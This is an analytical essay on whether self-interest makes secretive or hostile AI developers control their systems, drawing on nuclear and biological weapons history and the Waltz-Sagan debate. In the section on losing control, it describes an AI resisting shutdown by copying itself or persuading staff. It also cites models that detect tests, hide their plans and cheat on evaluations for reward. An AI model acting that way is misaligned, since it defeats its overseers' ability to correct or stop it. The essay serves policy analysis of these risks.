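# Does self-interest lead hostile or secretive AI developers to control their systems?

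## The question and the programmes used to answer it

According to the self-interest argument, a developer of powerful artificial intelligence (AI) will keep its systems under control because its own survival and power depend on doing so. People raise this argument most often about developers that outsiders cannot supervise, such as a military laboratory working in secret, a dictatorship, or a company that hides its results from regulators. Whether the argument is right affects how much governments need to worry about AI projects they cannot inspect, because if it is wrong, a secret project can be dangerous even when everyone in charge of it is sane and wants to live.

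The strongest short version of the argument does not depend on a developer's conscience. A system that escapes its developer endangers the developer along with everyone else, and perhaps first, since the developer is the one who might switch it off. A ruthless ruler has more reason than most to insist on obedience. *The Alignment Trap*, a post on an online forum, points out that dictators can never be certain of their subordinates' loyalty, and that AI might remove this limit. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) adds that a state which rules by fear cannot threaten a machine into compliance. Such a state therefore has a motive to get control right before an autonomous system stops following its instructions.

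Control measures are anything a developer does to make a dangerous system or material do only what the developer intends, such as design, testing, containment, monitoring and keeping the ability to stop it. Almost every developer takes some of these measures, so finding them is little evidence for the self-interest argument. That argument is right only if developers reliably achieve adequate control, and do so because of what they themselves stand to lose. Control is adequate when it reduces the risk to everyone affected to a level they could reasonably accept.

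Self-interest can give a developer some reason to take a precaution, but not enough. Suppose a precaution costs $10 million and would prevent expected harm of $100 million, of which $5 million would fall on the people who decide whether to take it. A purely self-interested developer would reject it, even though the other people at risk would want it. The $5 million that falls on the decision-makers is the developer's private stake, and the $95 million that falls on others is an externality.

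### Hostile, secretive and reckless developers

The argument covers several kinds of developer that are easy to confuse. A hostile developer intends its system to be used against others. The Soviet biological weapons programme was hostile in this sense. According to Smithson, in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, its war plans included using contagious diseases to attack cities.

A secretive developer hides its work, capabilities or accidents from outsiders, whether or not it means harm. Soviet military scientists, for example, also developed vaccines in secret. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes an anthrax vaccine that protected livestock, which more than two million animals received during the Second World War. They developed it in the same closed institutes that did the weapons research.

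A reckless developer accepts risks that most of the people exposed to them would reject. It may work openly, mean no harm and not believe in the danger, but it still imposes that danger on people who do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 research programmes in 37 countries aiming at artificial general intelligence (AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans). The people behind several of these programmes dismissed safety concerns.

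People who are hostile to others are not necessarily careless about their own safety. Smithson reports that many Soviet germ-weapons facilities had high-containment suites with airlocks, filtered air and protective gear with its own air supply. United Nations inspectors in Iraq, however, could hardly believe that the Iraqis had produced agents and filled munitions in buildings without physical containment. Both programmes served rulers who planned to use such weapons on enemy cities. Their large differences in money, scientific depth and experience are more likely to explain the gap in containment than any difference in malice. Even the Iraqi programme took some care, because its head of research, Rihab Taha, made her scientists work with less dangerous substitutes before they handled the real agents. The Soviet suites did not prevent fatal accidents, so neither case shows that a hostile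 developer takes enough precautions.

### What it means to lose control of an AI system

Engineers train a modern AI system rather than writing out its behaviour line by line, in part by rewarding outputs that look like what they want. The reward is only a stand-in for the real aim, and a capable system often finds unintended ways to collect it. According to Rendall and colleagues, developers also see what a system does in training but largely do not know why it does it. Many different goals can produce the same good conduct in training and then lead to different behaviour in new circumstances.

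A sufficiently capable system with the wrong goal has a reason to resist correction, even if it isn't conscious and doesn't hate people. More resources would help it reach almost any goal, and shutdown would almost always prevent it from reaching that goal. To avoid shutdown, it might copy itself to other computers or persuade the staff to leave it running.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developer's intentions in a way the developer cannot stop or reverse. Other definitions are stricter or looser. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reserves the term for systems that operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts that wording because it limits the term to catastrophes. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss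 of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, define it from the developer's point of view, as the point at which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer the system. They exclude a slower route, in which people hand over so many decisions to AI systems that oversight becomes impractical.

Control is also different from alignment. A system is aligned with its developer if it pursues the objectives the developer intends. Uuk and colleagues point out that a developer might still control an unaligned system through strong enough safeguards. Neither property protects a hostile developer's targets. A dictator with a perfectly obedient AI has avoided the loss of control that the self-interest argument is about, but can still use the AI to harm other people.

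Uuk and colleagues judged loss of control "weakly plausible" after grading 19 studies of eight relevant properties, including strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability to replicate. That grade describes the quality of the evidence, not a probability, and rests mostly on artificial tests of models available up to mid-2025. Rendall and colleagues cite newer evidence that systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward: investigations published in August 2026 of a hacking incident involving AI agents, OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face. The incident falls well short of a system nobody can stop, but it happened outside a constructed test, and the lack of such evidence was the main weakness in the older studies.

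### The programmes

Hostile and secretive AI developers do not publish their safety records, so most of the evidence on how such organisations handle dangers to themselves comes from weapons programmes whose secrets have partly become public.

The American bomb programme, the Manhattan Project, ran from 1942 until the end of 1946 and employed roughly 125,000 people at its peak. Most of them did not know what they were making. Vice-President Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945.

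Britain began its own work in 1941 under the cover name Tube Alloys, and many of its scientists joined the American project after 1943. In January 1947 a small group of ministers decided, without telling the full Cabinet, to build a British bomb. Parliament heard of the decision in May 1948, and the first test followed in October 1952. The programme was far smaller than the American and Soviet ones.

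The Soviet bomb programme started small in 1943. In August 1945 Stalin turned it into a crash effort and put Lavrenty Beria, the secret-police chief, in charge. The programme tested its first bomb in August 1949. Several hundred thousand people worked for it, including miners and prison labourers. Its main sites were closed towns left off public maps.

According to Zilinskas, the Soviet biological weapons programme had two generations. The first began around 1928 and used naturally occurring diseases. Some time between 1969 and 1971, the leadership decided to start a second, much larger one to exploit genetic engineering. The Soviet Union then helped to found the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans such weapons, and broke it for about two decades, until President Boris Yeltsin admitted the breach in 1992. Smithson estimates that about 65,000 people worked in 40 to 50 facilities.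 *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, lists five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and plants under civilian cover. The largest cover organisation, Biopreparat, was disguised as a pharmaceutical enterprise. *Nuclear Blindness* (1999) says that Western governments stopped considering the possibility of such programmes after the United States gave up its own and the treaty was agreed. The official documents are still classified. Most of what outsiders know comes from Biopreparat scientists who defected or later talked, and even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to follow decisions at the top.

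Iraq ran chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes under Saddam Hussein. It used chemical weapons against Iran from 1983, so the world knew it had them. The biological programme had faltered in the late 1970s and restarted in 1983. Smithson estimates that it employed about 500 people. After the Gulf War of 1991, its scientists had to sign a document accepting execution if they revealed its progress, and Iraq did not admit producing biological weapons until 1995. The nuclear programme was larger, with several thousand staff. It went underground after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and inspectors uncovered its extent in 1991.

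Aum Shinrikyo, the only case in this report not backed by a state, was a Japanese religious cult that grew out of a yoga group founded in 1984. It pursued biological and chemical weapons from about 1990 and released nerve gas in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The cult had about 10,000 followers in Japan, but only a small inner circle knew about the weapons.

### Where the comparison with AI is weak

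Bombs and microbes do not pursue goals or hide their faults, so a weapons laboratory that tested honestly could find a problem such as a worn filter. An AI system, however, can behave differently under test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites models that distinguish tests from real use, and models that learned to obscure their plans while cheating on tests of their performance. A developer might therefore test sincerely, out of pure self-interest, and still be falsely reassured. If a secret weapons programme failed to notice a plain mechanical fault, a similar organisation building AI would hardly do better, but a weapons programme's success may not carry over to AI.

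Software also costs almost nothing to copy, and each copy has the faults of the original. Contagious microbes are more like software in this respect than bombs are, because they multiply too, but they need hosts and cannot plan how they spread. Copying also spreads ordinary failures. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a figure of 88% for three companies' combined share of business use of language models through programming interfaces. A fault at one of them could affect many firms at once.

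Some differences between AI and weapons programmes favour the self-interest argument. A leak from a germ factory kills people nearby, but the officials who ordered the work may live far away. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) treats uncontrolled superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant domains, as a threat to developer and rival alike, and contrasts it with nuclear weapons on this point. If the paper is right, an AI developer could have a larger personal stake in control than anyone who ran a weapons programme. Obedience is also part of an AI system's value, whereas a germ weapon works equally well if the people who filled it fell ill. This gives developers an everyday reason to work on control, though a system that follows orders in routine use can still fail in a situation that nobody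 can reverse.

The setting is also different, as Rendall and colleagues do not yet see in AI the level of secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. Closed towns and death threats have little in common with today's AI companies, but are closer to the conditions expected of hostile or secretive developers, the group most often said to have a self-interest in controlling their systems.

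### From the wish to survive to adequate control

A developer's wish to survive leads to adequate control only if four conditions hold: exposure, knowledge, reporting and willingness to pay. If each condition held for nine in ten developers, independently of the others, all four would hold for only about two in three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). That share would be higher if failures clustered in the same developers, but it could not exceed nine in ten.

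Exposure means that the danger reaches the people who make the decisions, which gives them a large personal stake. A minister who lives a thousand kilometres from a plant, for example, is in little danger from faults in its ventilation.

Knowledge means that someone in the organisation finds out about the danger in time. Secret programmes make this harder through compartmentalisation, which means giving each worker only the information needed for their own task. This helps protect secrets from spies, but it can also stop information about a hazard from reaching the one colleague who would have recognised it.

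Through reporting, someone with the power to act learns what a technician knows. Whether people in an organisation report hazards and act on them depends largely on its safety culture, meaning its habits and priorities around safety. A leader who punishes bad news may never hear of a danger, even when fully exposed to it.

A leader who is exposed to the danger and well informed about it may still be unwilling to give up money or time for safety while rivals press on. Economists and philosophers study this with race models, mathematical models in which rivals trade safety against the chance of finishing first. Results differ on whether fear of catastrophe is enough to make a racer hold back. Roussel and colleagues find that pausing development is in a state's own interest once the harm from losing control is large enough relative to the prize. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic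 Risk* (2025) finds nearly the opposite, that a catastrophe striking winner and loser alike does not affect when each racer chooses to deploy, however large it is. Holding back alone gives a developer little safety if it expects a rival's system to cause the same disaster as its own.

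## The argument that survival is motive enough

Strategists made the self-interest argument about nuclear weapons long before anyone applied it to AI. *Reflections on nuclear optimism* (Woods, 2002) traces it to the French strategist Pierre Gallois, who argued around 1960 that leaders facing annihilation would all learn to measure risk in the same way. But Gallois doubted that every government would learn this, and he wanted the United States to keep a second check on any weapons it helped to spread. This early version of the argument therefore relied partly on an outside supervisor, which a secretive developer does not have.

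### Waltz: states that want to survive will take care

Kenneth Waltz gives the best-known version of the argument that needs no supervisor in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981). He starts from the fact that no world government protects states, so each must look after its own security. He argues that leaders take more care when they have more to lose. They may start a conventional war on a hopeful guess because they expect even defeat to be limited. With nuclear weapons, a rough estimate of the damage is enough to frighten them, since it hardly matters whether they would lose two cities or ten.

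Waltz assumes only that rulers want to still have a country to rule, not that they are wise or kind. Idi Amin, the Ugandan dictator, slaughtered members of tribes he disliked, but he stopped provoking Britain once it seemed British troops might come.

Waltz concludes that new nuclear states will guard their weapons well. They have "every incentive" to do so, because a warhead that accidentally struck another country could bring retaliation. Waltz also thinks they will be able to, because a state that can build warheads has trained scientists, one that buys them must hire technicians, and a small arsenal is easier to manage than a large one. The existing nuclear powers all controlled their first, crude weapons, even when relations between them were most bitter. The least stable governments are unlikely to start a nuclear programme, because it takes years to bring any benefit and is no use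 against a coup.

In this account, much of the leader's personal stake in avoiding a mistake comes from the threat that other states would retaliate with missiles. A warhead that exploded in its own depot would kill soldiers and townspeople, but no foreign power would retaliate. An AI system that escaped, however, might harm its developer without any action by a rival. A smaller or untraceable failure might do the developer very little harm.

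### Sagan: organisations handle the weapons

Waltz's main opponent, Scott Sagan, agrees that leaders do not want a nuclear war. In *A nuclear Iran*, a 2007 debate with Waltz, Sagan objected that "imperfect, normal human beings inside imperfect, normal organizations" control the weapons, rather than states or statesmen.

Sagan's *More Will Be Worse* (2003), a chapter in his book with Waltz, draws on research into how large organisations work. Their members cannot think every decision through, so they follow routines and often settle for the first acceptable option. They come to pursue whatever their superiors measure and lose sight of why it was measured. They also compete with one another, and a commander may benefit from a bigger budget or a clean record even when neither helps the country.

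One of Sagan's examples is the US Strategic Air Command, which ran the country's long-range nuclear bombers. In the mid-1950s it planned to send the bombers in a crisis to overseas bases that a surprise Soviet attack could have destroyed. Air force rules increased the danger by requiring the facilities on each base to be close together, to save money on utilities, pipelines and roads. Keeping the bombers safe was vital to the country's survival, yet the command's officers resisted when analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, pointed out the problem. The officers feared outside interference, and some worried about embarrassment in front of Congress. The plans changed only after the analysts bypassed them and went to senior air force leaders.

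Sagan's view of accidents follows that of the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that serious accidents are eventually bound to happen in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can foresee and whose steps follow too quickly for anyone to intervene. Adding safeguards can make such a system harder to understand. For instance, the Strategic Air Command kept a bomber circling above an early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, so that its crew could report whether a dead radar link meant a fault or an attack. In January 1968 a bomber on this watch crashed near the base with four thermonuclear weapons on board. There was no nuclear explosion, but one would have looked like proof of a Soviet strike.

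People may also hide what went wrong. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana rigged their missiles so they could launch them without higher approval. When investigators came, someone altered the evidence to keep this from senior commanders. Sagan treats the United States as a hard test because it had a professional military under firm civilian control. Waltz could reply that none of these incidents ended in a nuclear explosion.

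Sagan expects newer nuclear states to do worse. United Nations inspectors found that Iraq's bomb design used so much uranium that the weapon would always have been close to going off. One inspector said he would not want to be nearby if it fell off a desk. Iraq never built this bomb, and its engineers might have improved the design, but it was not yet safe even though Saddam Hussein wanted to survive.

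A ruler's wish to survive can lead him to give up some control over his weapons, as Saddam did during the Gulf War. He feared that an attack on Baghdad would kill the leadership before it could give orders, so he authorised officers of a security force to fire biological and chemical weapons at Israel if they believed that a nuclear weapon had hit the capital. They could have taken a loss of all communication with Baghdad as evidence of such a strike. In January 1991 American aircraft bombed an ammunition bunker near Basra, and the blast was so large that the Soviets and Israelis both contacted Washington to ask whether it was nuclear. Saddam's officers might have mistaken it for a nuclear explosion.

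The two men also disagree about soldiers. Waltz thinks they may be more cautious than civilians, because they dislike fighting in unfamiliar conditions. Sagan points to American generals who kept recommending a preventive attack on the Soviet Union after President Truman rejected it. In *The Perils of Proliferation in South Asia*, Sagan (2001) adds the case of India's army chief, Krishnaswami Sundarji, who began an exercise with about 250,000 troops near Pakistan in 1986. A fellow general later wrote that the exercise was a plan to bring about a war, and that Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi did not know this. Other scholars regard the crisis that followed as a misunderstanding. If the fellow general's account is right, India's leaders had no single view of what the country's survival required.

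### Waltz's replies and the critics of both men

Waltz replied mainly with the historical record. In the 2007 debate, he said that every country with nuclear weapons had behaved cautiously, whatever outsiders thought of it, and that nobody had ever attacked one in a way that threatened its vital interests. In *Waltz Responds* (2010), he added that the weapons had spread slowly, to only nine states, and that weak new owners were less worrying than the strong rivals of the past.

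A powerful weapon can make its owner feel safe enough to take new risks. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and fought in the Kargil district of Kashmir the next year, and more than a thousand soldiers died. According to *Recasting the Proliferation Optimism-Pessimism Debate* (Knopf, 2002), Waltz then conceded that nuclear states may fight limited wars, but maintained that fear of nuclear war would keep them limited. In *Sagan Responds* (2010), Sagan thinks the bomb helped to cause the fighting, because Pakistan's generals believed it would shield them while they moved soldiers across the Line of Control.

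Waltz's earlier work offered another defence, that states need not be rational, because those that do badly "fall by the wayside" while others copy the successful. Sagan answers that, with nuclear weapons, falling by the wayside means using them. Others can learn from a failure only if they survive it.

Several of the studies that Knopf surveys judged Waltz's theory the better predictor, since crises between China and the Soviet Union and between India and Pakistan had ended without full-scale war. Knopf considers this the wrong test for policy, because a theory that is right nearly every time can still be a poor guide if the exceptions are catastrophic. Peter Lavoy, a reviewer, sided with Waltz on many points but warned that policymakers must worry about the 1% of cases where Waltz might be wrong. Michael Krepon, in *Kenneth Waltz* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009), called the debate an unfair fight,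 because Sagan has to be right only once. If each of ten AI developers independently had a 99% chance of keeping control of its systems, the chance that at least one would fail would be nearly 10% (1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096).

Knopf also suggests that the two theories complement each other, with Waltz describing how states usually behave and Sagan explaining the exceptions. That seems the most sensible reading of the evidence, and it means we cannot tell from a long run of careful behaviour, by states or by AI developers, whether self-interest is enough.

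The National Interest's review of the debate, *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, criticises both men. It objects that Sagan's focus on bad management implies that well-managed nuclear weapons would keep the peace. Against Waltz, it argues that frightened governments still take large risks. American leaders in 1962 wanted to survive, but they also had other aims, and they accepted a confrontation over Soviet missiles in Cuba even though Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, had warned that it could well lead to general war.

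Knopf asks in passing why the dread of destruction, if it is as strong as Waltz believes, does not stop most states from wanting nuclear weapons. One could ask the same of anyone who builds an AI system they believe might escape their control. By going ahead, they have already accepted some risk to themselves in return for what they hope to gain.

### What one leader would pay for safety

Woods complains that arguing over whether states are rational or ruled by routine does not refute Waltz's theory, because the choice between the two assumptions is a matter of taste. We can therefore grant Waltz's assumptions and see what follows for a single leader who develops a dangerous AI system, has no rival, knows the risks exactly and commands an organisation that carries out every order.

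Such a leader adopts a safeguard if its expected benefit is greater than what the leader gives up for it. The benefit is the reduction in the chance of disaster multiplied by what the leader would lose in one. Suppose the leader values survival at 100 units and must give up 2 units for a safeguard that cuts the chance of disaster from 10% to 5%. The benefit is 5% of 100, or 5 units, so the leader adopts the safeguard.

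Now suppose the leader has an 80% chance of falling from power anyway. Preventing the disaster helps this leader only in the remaining 20% of cases, so survival is worth 20 rather than 100. The same safeguard is then worth only 1, so the leader refuses it.

After buying the first safeguard, the secure leader may consider a second, which also costs 2 but cuts the chance only from 5% to 4.9%. The second safeguard saves this leader 0.1, but if society as a whole has 10,000 at stake, it saves society 10.

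| Who decides | At stake | Chance of disaster | Saving | Cost | Worth buying? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure leader | 100 | 10% to 5% | 5 | 2 | Yes |
| Leader likely to fall | 20 | 10% to 5% | 1 | 2 | No |
| Secure leader | 100 | 5% to 4.9% | 0.1 | 2 | No |
| Society | 10,000 | 5% to 4.9% | 10 | 2 | Yes |

Waltz is right about the first row. Self-interest leads to some control, starting with safeguards that require little and work well. But the secure leader stops at a 5% chance of disaster, which few of the people exposed would consider adequate. This leader will give up at most 1 for each percentage point of risk removed, whereas society would gain by giving up as much as 100. The leader who expects to fall does far more damage by refusing to give up 2 for a first safeguard that would save society 500.

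The gap between leaders' own losses and everyone else's grows with the size of the disaster. Leaders can lose their lives and power only once, so a disaster that kills a hundred million people may be no worse for them than one that kills a million. They also have little selfish reason to prevent a disaster that would probably come after their death or retirement.

The secure leader can skip the second safeguard without being irrational or malicious. An outsider could make the safeguard worthwhile for the leader by paying slightly more than 1.9 towards it, but only if the outsider knew it was missing, which a secretive developer would hide. If there were a rival, safety would also reduce the leader's chance of winning, which is the trade-off represented in race models.

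### Leaders who gamble because they are losing

A leader in trouble may not only refuse safeguards but also seek out danger. Political scientists call this gambling for resurrection, a term also used for failing banks that make very risky loans because only luck can save them. George Downs and David Rocke applied the idea to war in 1994. A leader who will lose office after any defeat has a reason to fight on, because a worse defeat would do more harm to the country without leaving the leader any worse off. Hein Goemans later extended the argument to rulers who expect prison or death even after a small defeat.

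Suppose an AI developer's leader has a 20% chance of staying in power. Rushing an untested system into service would raise this to 40%, provided the system does not cause a disaster that destroys the leader along with everyone else. The gamble improves the leader's chances as long as the risk of disaster is below 50%, since at 50% the overall chance of staying in power would be half of 40%, the same 20% as before. A second leader who wants to survive just as much, but already has a 90% chance of staying in power, would refuse the gamble if the risk of disaster were above 10%, because rushing could raise that chance to 100% at most.

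Sagan describes a real gamble of this kind, though the stakes were smaller. In October 1966, during the Cultural Revolution, Marshal Nie Rongzhen had a missile with a live nuclear warhead fired 800 kilometres across China. Nie apparently knew the danger, but wanted a dramatic success to protect the weapons programme from political radicals. The test succeeded. In the 2007 debate, Waltz named China during the Cultural Revolution as a country that had handled its weapons cautiously. China was cautious in its dealings with other nuclear powers, but this test was hardly cautious.

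Waltz found it easy to believe that Hitler, given nuclear weapons in 1945, would have fired them whatever the consequences for Germany. But he thought two things made such a desperate act less likely: other countries would avoid driving a nuclear state to despair, and people may stop obeying a losing ruler. Hitler apparently ordered the use of poison gas early in 1945, and nobody obeyed.

Both protections look weaker for AI. The first depends on subordinates who can refuse orders, and a ruler who can hand their work to machines needs fewer subordinates. The second depends on outsiders who know what the leader has and can relieve the pressure. No foreign government can remove the threats facing a leader who fears a coup or a company head who is about to run out of money.

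The strategist Albert Wohlstetter described a scenario in which Soviet leaders launch a nuclear attack to save a collapsing regime. Waltz asked how the attack was supposed to save them. A desperate risk makes sense only if it might work, and firing missiles at a country that can fire back has almost no chance of saving a regime. An AI system might expose plotters, win a war or rescue a failing company, so desperate leaders have more reason to take risks with AI than with a nuclear attack.

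### People who do not value their own survival

Someone who puts no value on staying alive gains nothing from a safeguard that protects only them. Someone who wants a catastrophe would even make sacrifices to remove it. Sagan notes that by 1945 Hitler thought the German people deserved destruction, and that apocalyptic cults have tried to get nuclear weapons.

A person can welcome the deaths of others, or expect the end of the world, and still hope to survive. The leader of a cult such as Aum Shinrikyo might still want to avoid being poisoned in his own laboratory. Even someone who intends to die needs some control. A suicide bomber, for example, needs the bomb not to explode on the way to the target. Similarly, a group planning a final attack with an AI system would want the system to follow orders until the attack began, but would have no selfish reason to keep the ability to stop it afterwards.

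People like this probably seldom run large programmes, since governing a country or a company for long usually takes some interest in the future. Waltz was not very worried about the small groups that remain. In 2010 he called terrorists "a big annoyance" who could do a fair amount of damage but not tear a society apart. That judgement depends on small groups staying weak, and it would be less safe if they could cheaply copy a capable AI system. Sagan's remedy for nuclear terrorism, as The National Interest's review reports it, is to stop unstable states from building weapons that terrorists might obtain. This remedy does not depend on what terrorists want for themselves, because it keeps them from getting the weapons.

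## Safeguards that secret weapons programmes did build

The Manhattan Project's physicists checked whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Hardly anyone outside the project knew about the bomb, so no outsider could have made them check. Other secret programmes put their warheads under special guard, and one switched its deadliest experiments to remote control. These precautions are the best historical evidence for the self-interest argument.

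### Would the bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In the summer of 1942, about eight physicists met in Berkeley, California, to discuss how an atomic bomb might work. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the explosion could burn the whole atmosphere. An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei, but great heat can also make light nuclei fuse and release energy, as in stars. The bomb's heat might fuse nuclei of nitrogen, which makes up most of the air, and each fusion might help to set off more.

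In a 1991 interview printed in the journalist John Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, the physicist Hans Bethe described what followed. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon head the new bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, "got quite excited" and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe meanwhile worked out whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react, and found it "incredibly unlikely". Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed.

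Compton recalled in a 1956 memoir that it seemed better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that he also remembered agreeing with Oppenheimer that they needed further experiments to rule out the danger.

This is close to an ideal case for the self-interest argument. The fire would have killed everyone who had a say in the decision. They heard of the danger three years before the first test, and a few physicists investigated it without causing any delay.

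Teller and two colleagues, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin, set out the full argument in August 1946, in a secret Los Alamos report numbered LA-602. Konopinski and Teller seem to have written an earlier version in 1943. They reasoned that air hot enough for fusion also loses energy quickly. Fast electrons give off X-rays when they pass close to nuclei, and the X-rays escape because air is transparent to them. The three physicists compared the two rates:

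safety factor = energy lost per second ÷ energy gained from fusion per second

The nitrogen reaction can sustain itself only if the safety factor, the ratio of energy lost to energy produced, falls below 1. Where the physicists were unsure, they chose the more dangerous assumption, such as that nitrogen nuclei react whenever they collide hard enough. Even so, the safety factor was in the thousands at lower temperatures, and its lowest value was about 1.6, at more than 100 billion degrees.

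The argument did not depend only on the small margin of 1.6, so the physicists would have had to make several unrelated mistakes for the atmosphere to burn. Wiescher and Langanke note that a nuclear explosion heats the air to only a few million degrees. LA-602 estimated that only a bomb larger than 1,000 cubic metres could heat enough air to the dangerous temperature, and that the electrons would then lose energy in another way, widening the margin further.

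The check also had weaknesses. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse before the first test, code-named Trinity, in July 1945. Wiescher and Langanke conclude that the physicists could not yet call ignition impossible. Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator in the early 1950s to measure the reaction, and found that fusion was less likely than LA-602 had assumed. Everyone who did the calculations worked for the project. Teller, who helped dismiss the danger, was the chief promoter of a much larger fusion bomb. Bethe told Horgan that Compton never saw the calculations. James Conant, another of the project's leaders, watched the Trinity flash last longer than expected and thought for a moment that the atmosphere had caught fire.

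The first nuclear test didn't ignite the atmosphere, but that is little evidence of how careful the physicists were, because nobody would have survived to write about it if it had.

### The threshold of three in a million

The best-known detail of the story, a three-in-a-million chance of destroying the earth, is probably not true. It comes from an interview with Compton that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959 in The American Weekly, a newspaper supplement. In Buck's account, Compton had decided to go ahead only if the chance was below about that figure, and the calculated chance came out slightly lower. The science writer Philip Ball, in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, wonders how much of this interview took place, because many of Compton's remarks repeat his memoir almost word for word. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, a ninth of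 Buck's.

Bethe later wrote that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that ignition was not a matter of probabilities. He was probably right that nobody had calculated a probability. LA-602 compares rates of energy gain and loss, and it contains no step that could turn a safety factor of 1.6 into odds.

The main uncertainty was whether the physicists had understood the physics. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), which uses the story to introduce a model of rivalry, calls the idea of such an exact figure "pure fantasy". It notes that an early American hydrogen bomb exploded with two and a half times the calculated force because its designers had wrongly assumed that one ingredient of the fuel was nearly inert. If one calculation in a thousand contains a mistake this serious, the overall risk stays below three in a million only if a mistaken calculation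 would lead to ignition less than 0.3% of the time. The gap between millions and billions of degrees makes that believable, but accepting it still requires a judgement about how good the whole argument was.

If Compton did set the threshold, self-interest does not explain it well. A risk of three in a million was smaller than the chance that a man of 52, Compton's age in July 1945, would die of ordinary causes on any given day. Someone who cared only about his own life would have had no reason to insist on odds that good. For the roughly 2.3 billion people then alive, the same risk meant an expected loss of about 7,000 lives. A limit that strict makes sense only for someone worried about other people, as Compton's remark about mankind suggests he was.

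The first serious objection from someone less involved came early in 1946, when the navy was preparing an underwater test. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, wrote that nobody could justify to an outsider even a slight risk of such a catastrophe. He worried mainly that the public would turn against science if it learned that the safety argument was flimsy. The letter reached General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, but it is unclear whether it changed anything. That same month Bethe made the case publicly in an essay that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists republished in 2020. He argued that nuclear reactions in the material around a bomb would be rarer than those in stars, and that even in the sun the carbon would take millions of years to burn up. The essay gave outsiders an argument they could check, eight months after the first explosion.

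### Hitler and the burning star

A similar story about Hitler would be better evidence if it showed a hostile ruler holding back out of fear for himself. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, wrote in a 1970 memoir that he asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg in 1942 whether a chain reaction might continue without end, and that Heisenberg gave no clear answer. Speer wrote that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" at the thought of ruling a glowing star, though Hitler sometimes joked that scientists might one day set the globe on fire.

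Polborn says that this fear contributed to Hitler's decision not to pursue the bomb. Nautilus disagrees and attributes the decision to German scientists' doubts that they could finish a bomb in time to affect the war. The money went to the V-2 rocket instead. Speer is also an unreliable witness. He told his biographer Gitta Sereny (*Albert Speer*, 1995) that his grandfather had left no money, but on the first page of his memoir he calls the same man a prosperous architect. Even if Hitler did say these things, he gave up very little by dropping a weapon that his experts did not expect to finish in time.

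### Guarding warheads against one's own officers

Rulers who own nuclear weapons have to hand them to soldiers, and soldiers sometimes overthrow rulers. The Soviet leadership dealt with this by keeping the warheads away from the officers who would fire them and giving them to the 12th Main Directorate, a branch of the defence ministry. According to *12th Main Directorate*, a profile by the Federation of American Scientists, the directorate was effectively invisible to the public in Soviet times and nearly as well hidden from the rest of the army. The headquarters of a military district, which commanded the ordinary forces of a whole region, knew the directorate's units there only by code names and lacked accurate information about their locations.

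An informant told the CIA (1963) that the KGB, the Soviet political police, also guarded the warhead depots and escorted warheads by rail or air to the units that were to receive them. This is one man's account, but it fits how Soviet leaders treated their generals. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev dismissed his defence minister, Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the country's most celebrated soldier, for weakening the Communist Party's hold on the army.

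Under this arrangement, neither a rebellious missile commander nor a rebellious depot commander had both missiles and warheads. It also made Soviet forces less ready for war, because a surprise American attack might have destroyed the missiles and bombers before the warheads arrived. Soviet leaders accepted a weaker defence against a foreign enemy in order to be safer from their own officers, a much greater sacrifice than the Manhattan Project made to check its calculations.

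Separate guardians are no help if they conspire. In August 1991 the head of the KGB and the defence minister both joined the plot to depose Mikhail Gorbachev. The Heritage Foundation's *Who Controls the Soviet Nuclear Arsenal?*, written during the break-up of the Soviet Union, still describes military and KGB troops as controlling the weapons.

American leaders also hesitated to trust their armed forces with the bomb. In the first years after the war, a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, kept custody of the warheads. The military gradually took them over during the 1950s and moved many to Europe, where allied forces were to use some of them if war broke out. Members of Congress who toured the European bases in 1960 found allied aircraft loaded with American bombs, with little more than a single American sentry to stop anyone from taking off.

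In June 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered coded locks, called permissive action links, for nuclear weapons in Europe. The locks keep a weapon inert until someone enters the right code. Feaver (2017), a political scientist, told Congress that a country wants its weapons always to work when the president orders their use and never to work otherwise, and that a measure that helps with one aim can damage the other. He describes the history of nuclear command as a long debate between civilian and military leaders over this balance. Officers who expected to fight with damaged communications could be unable to use a weapon when they most needed it if they didn't have the code.

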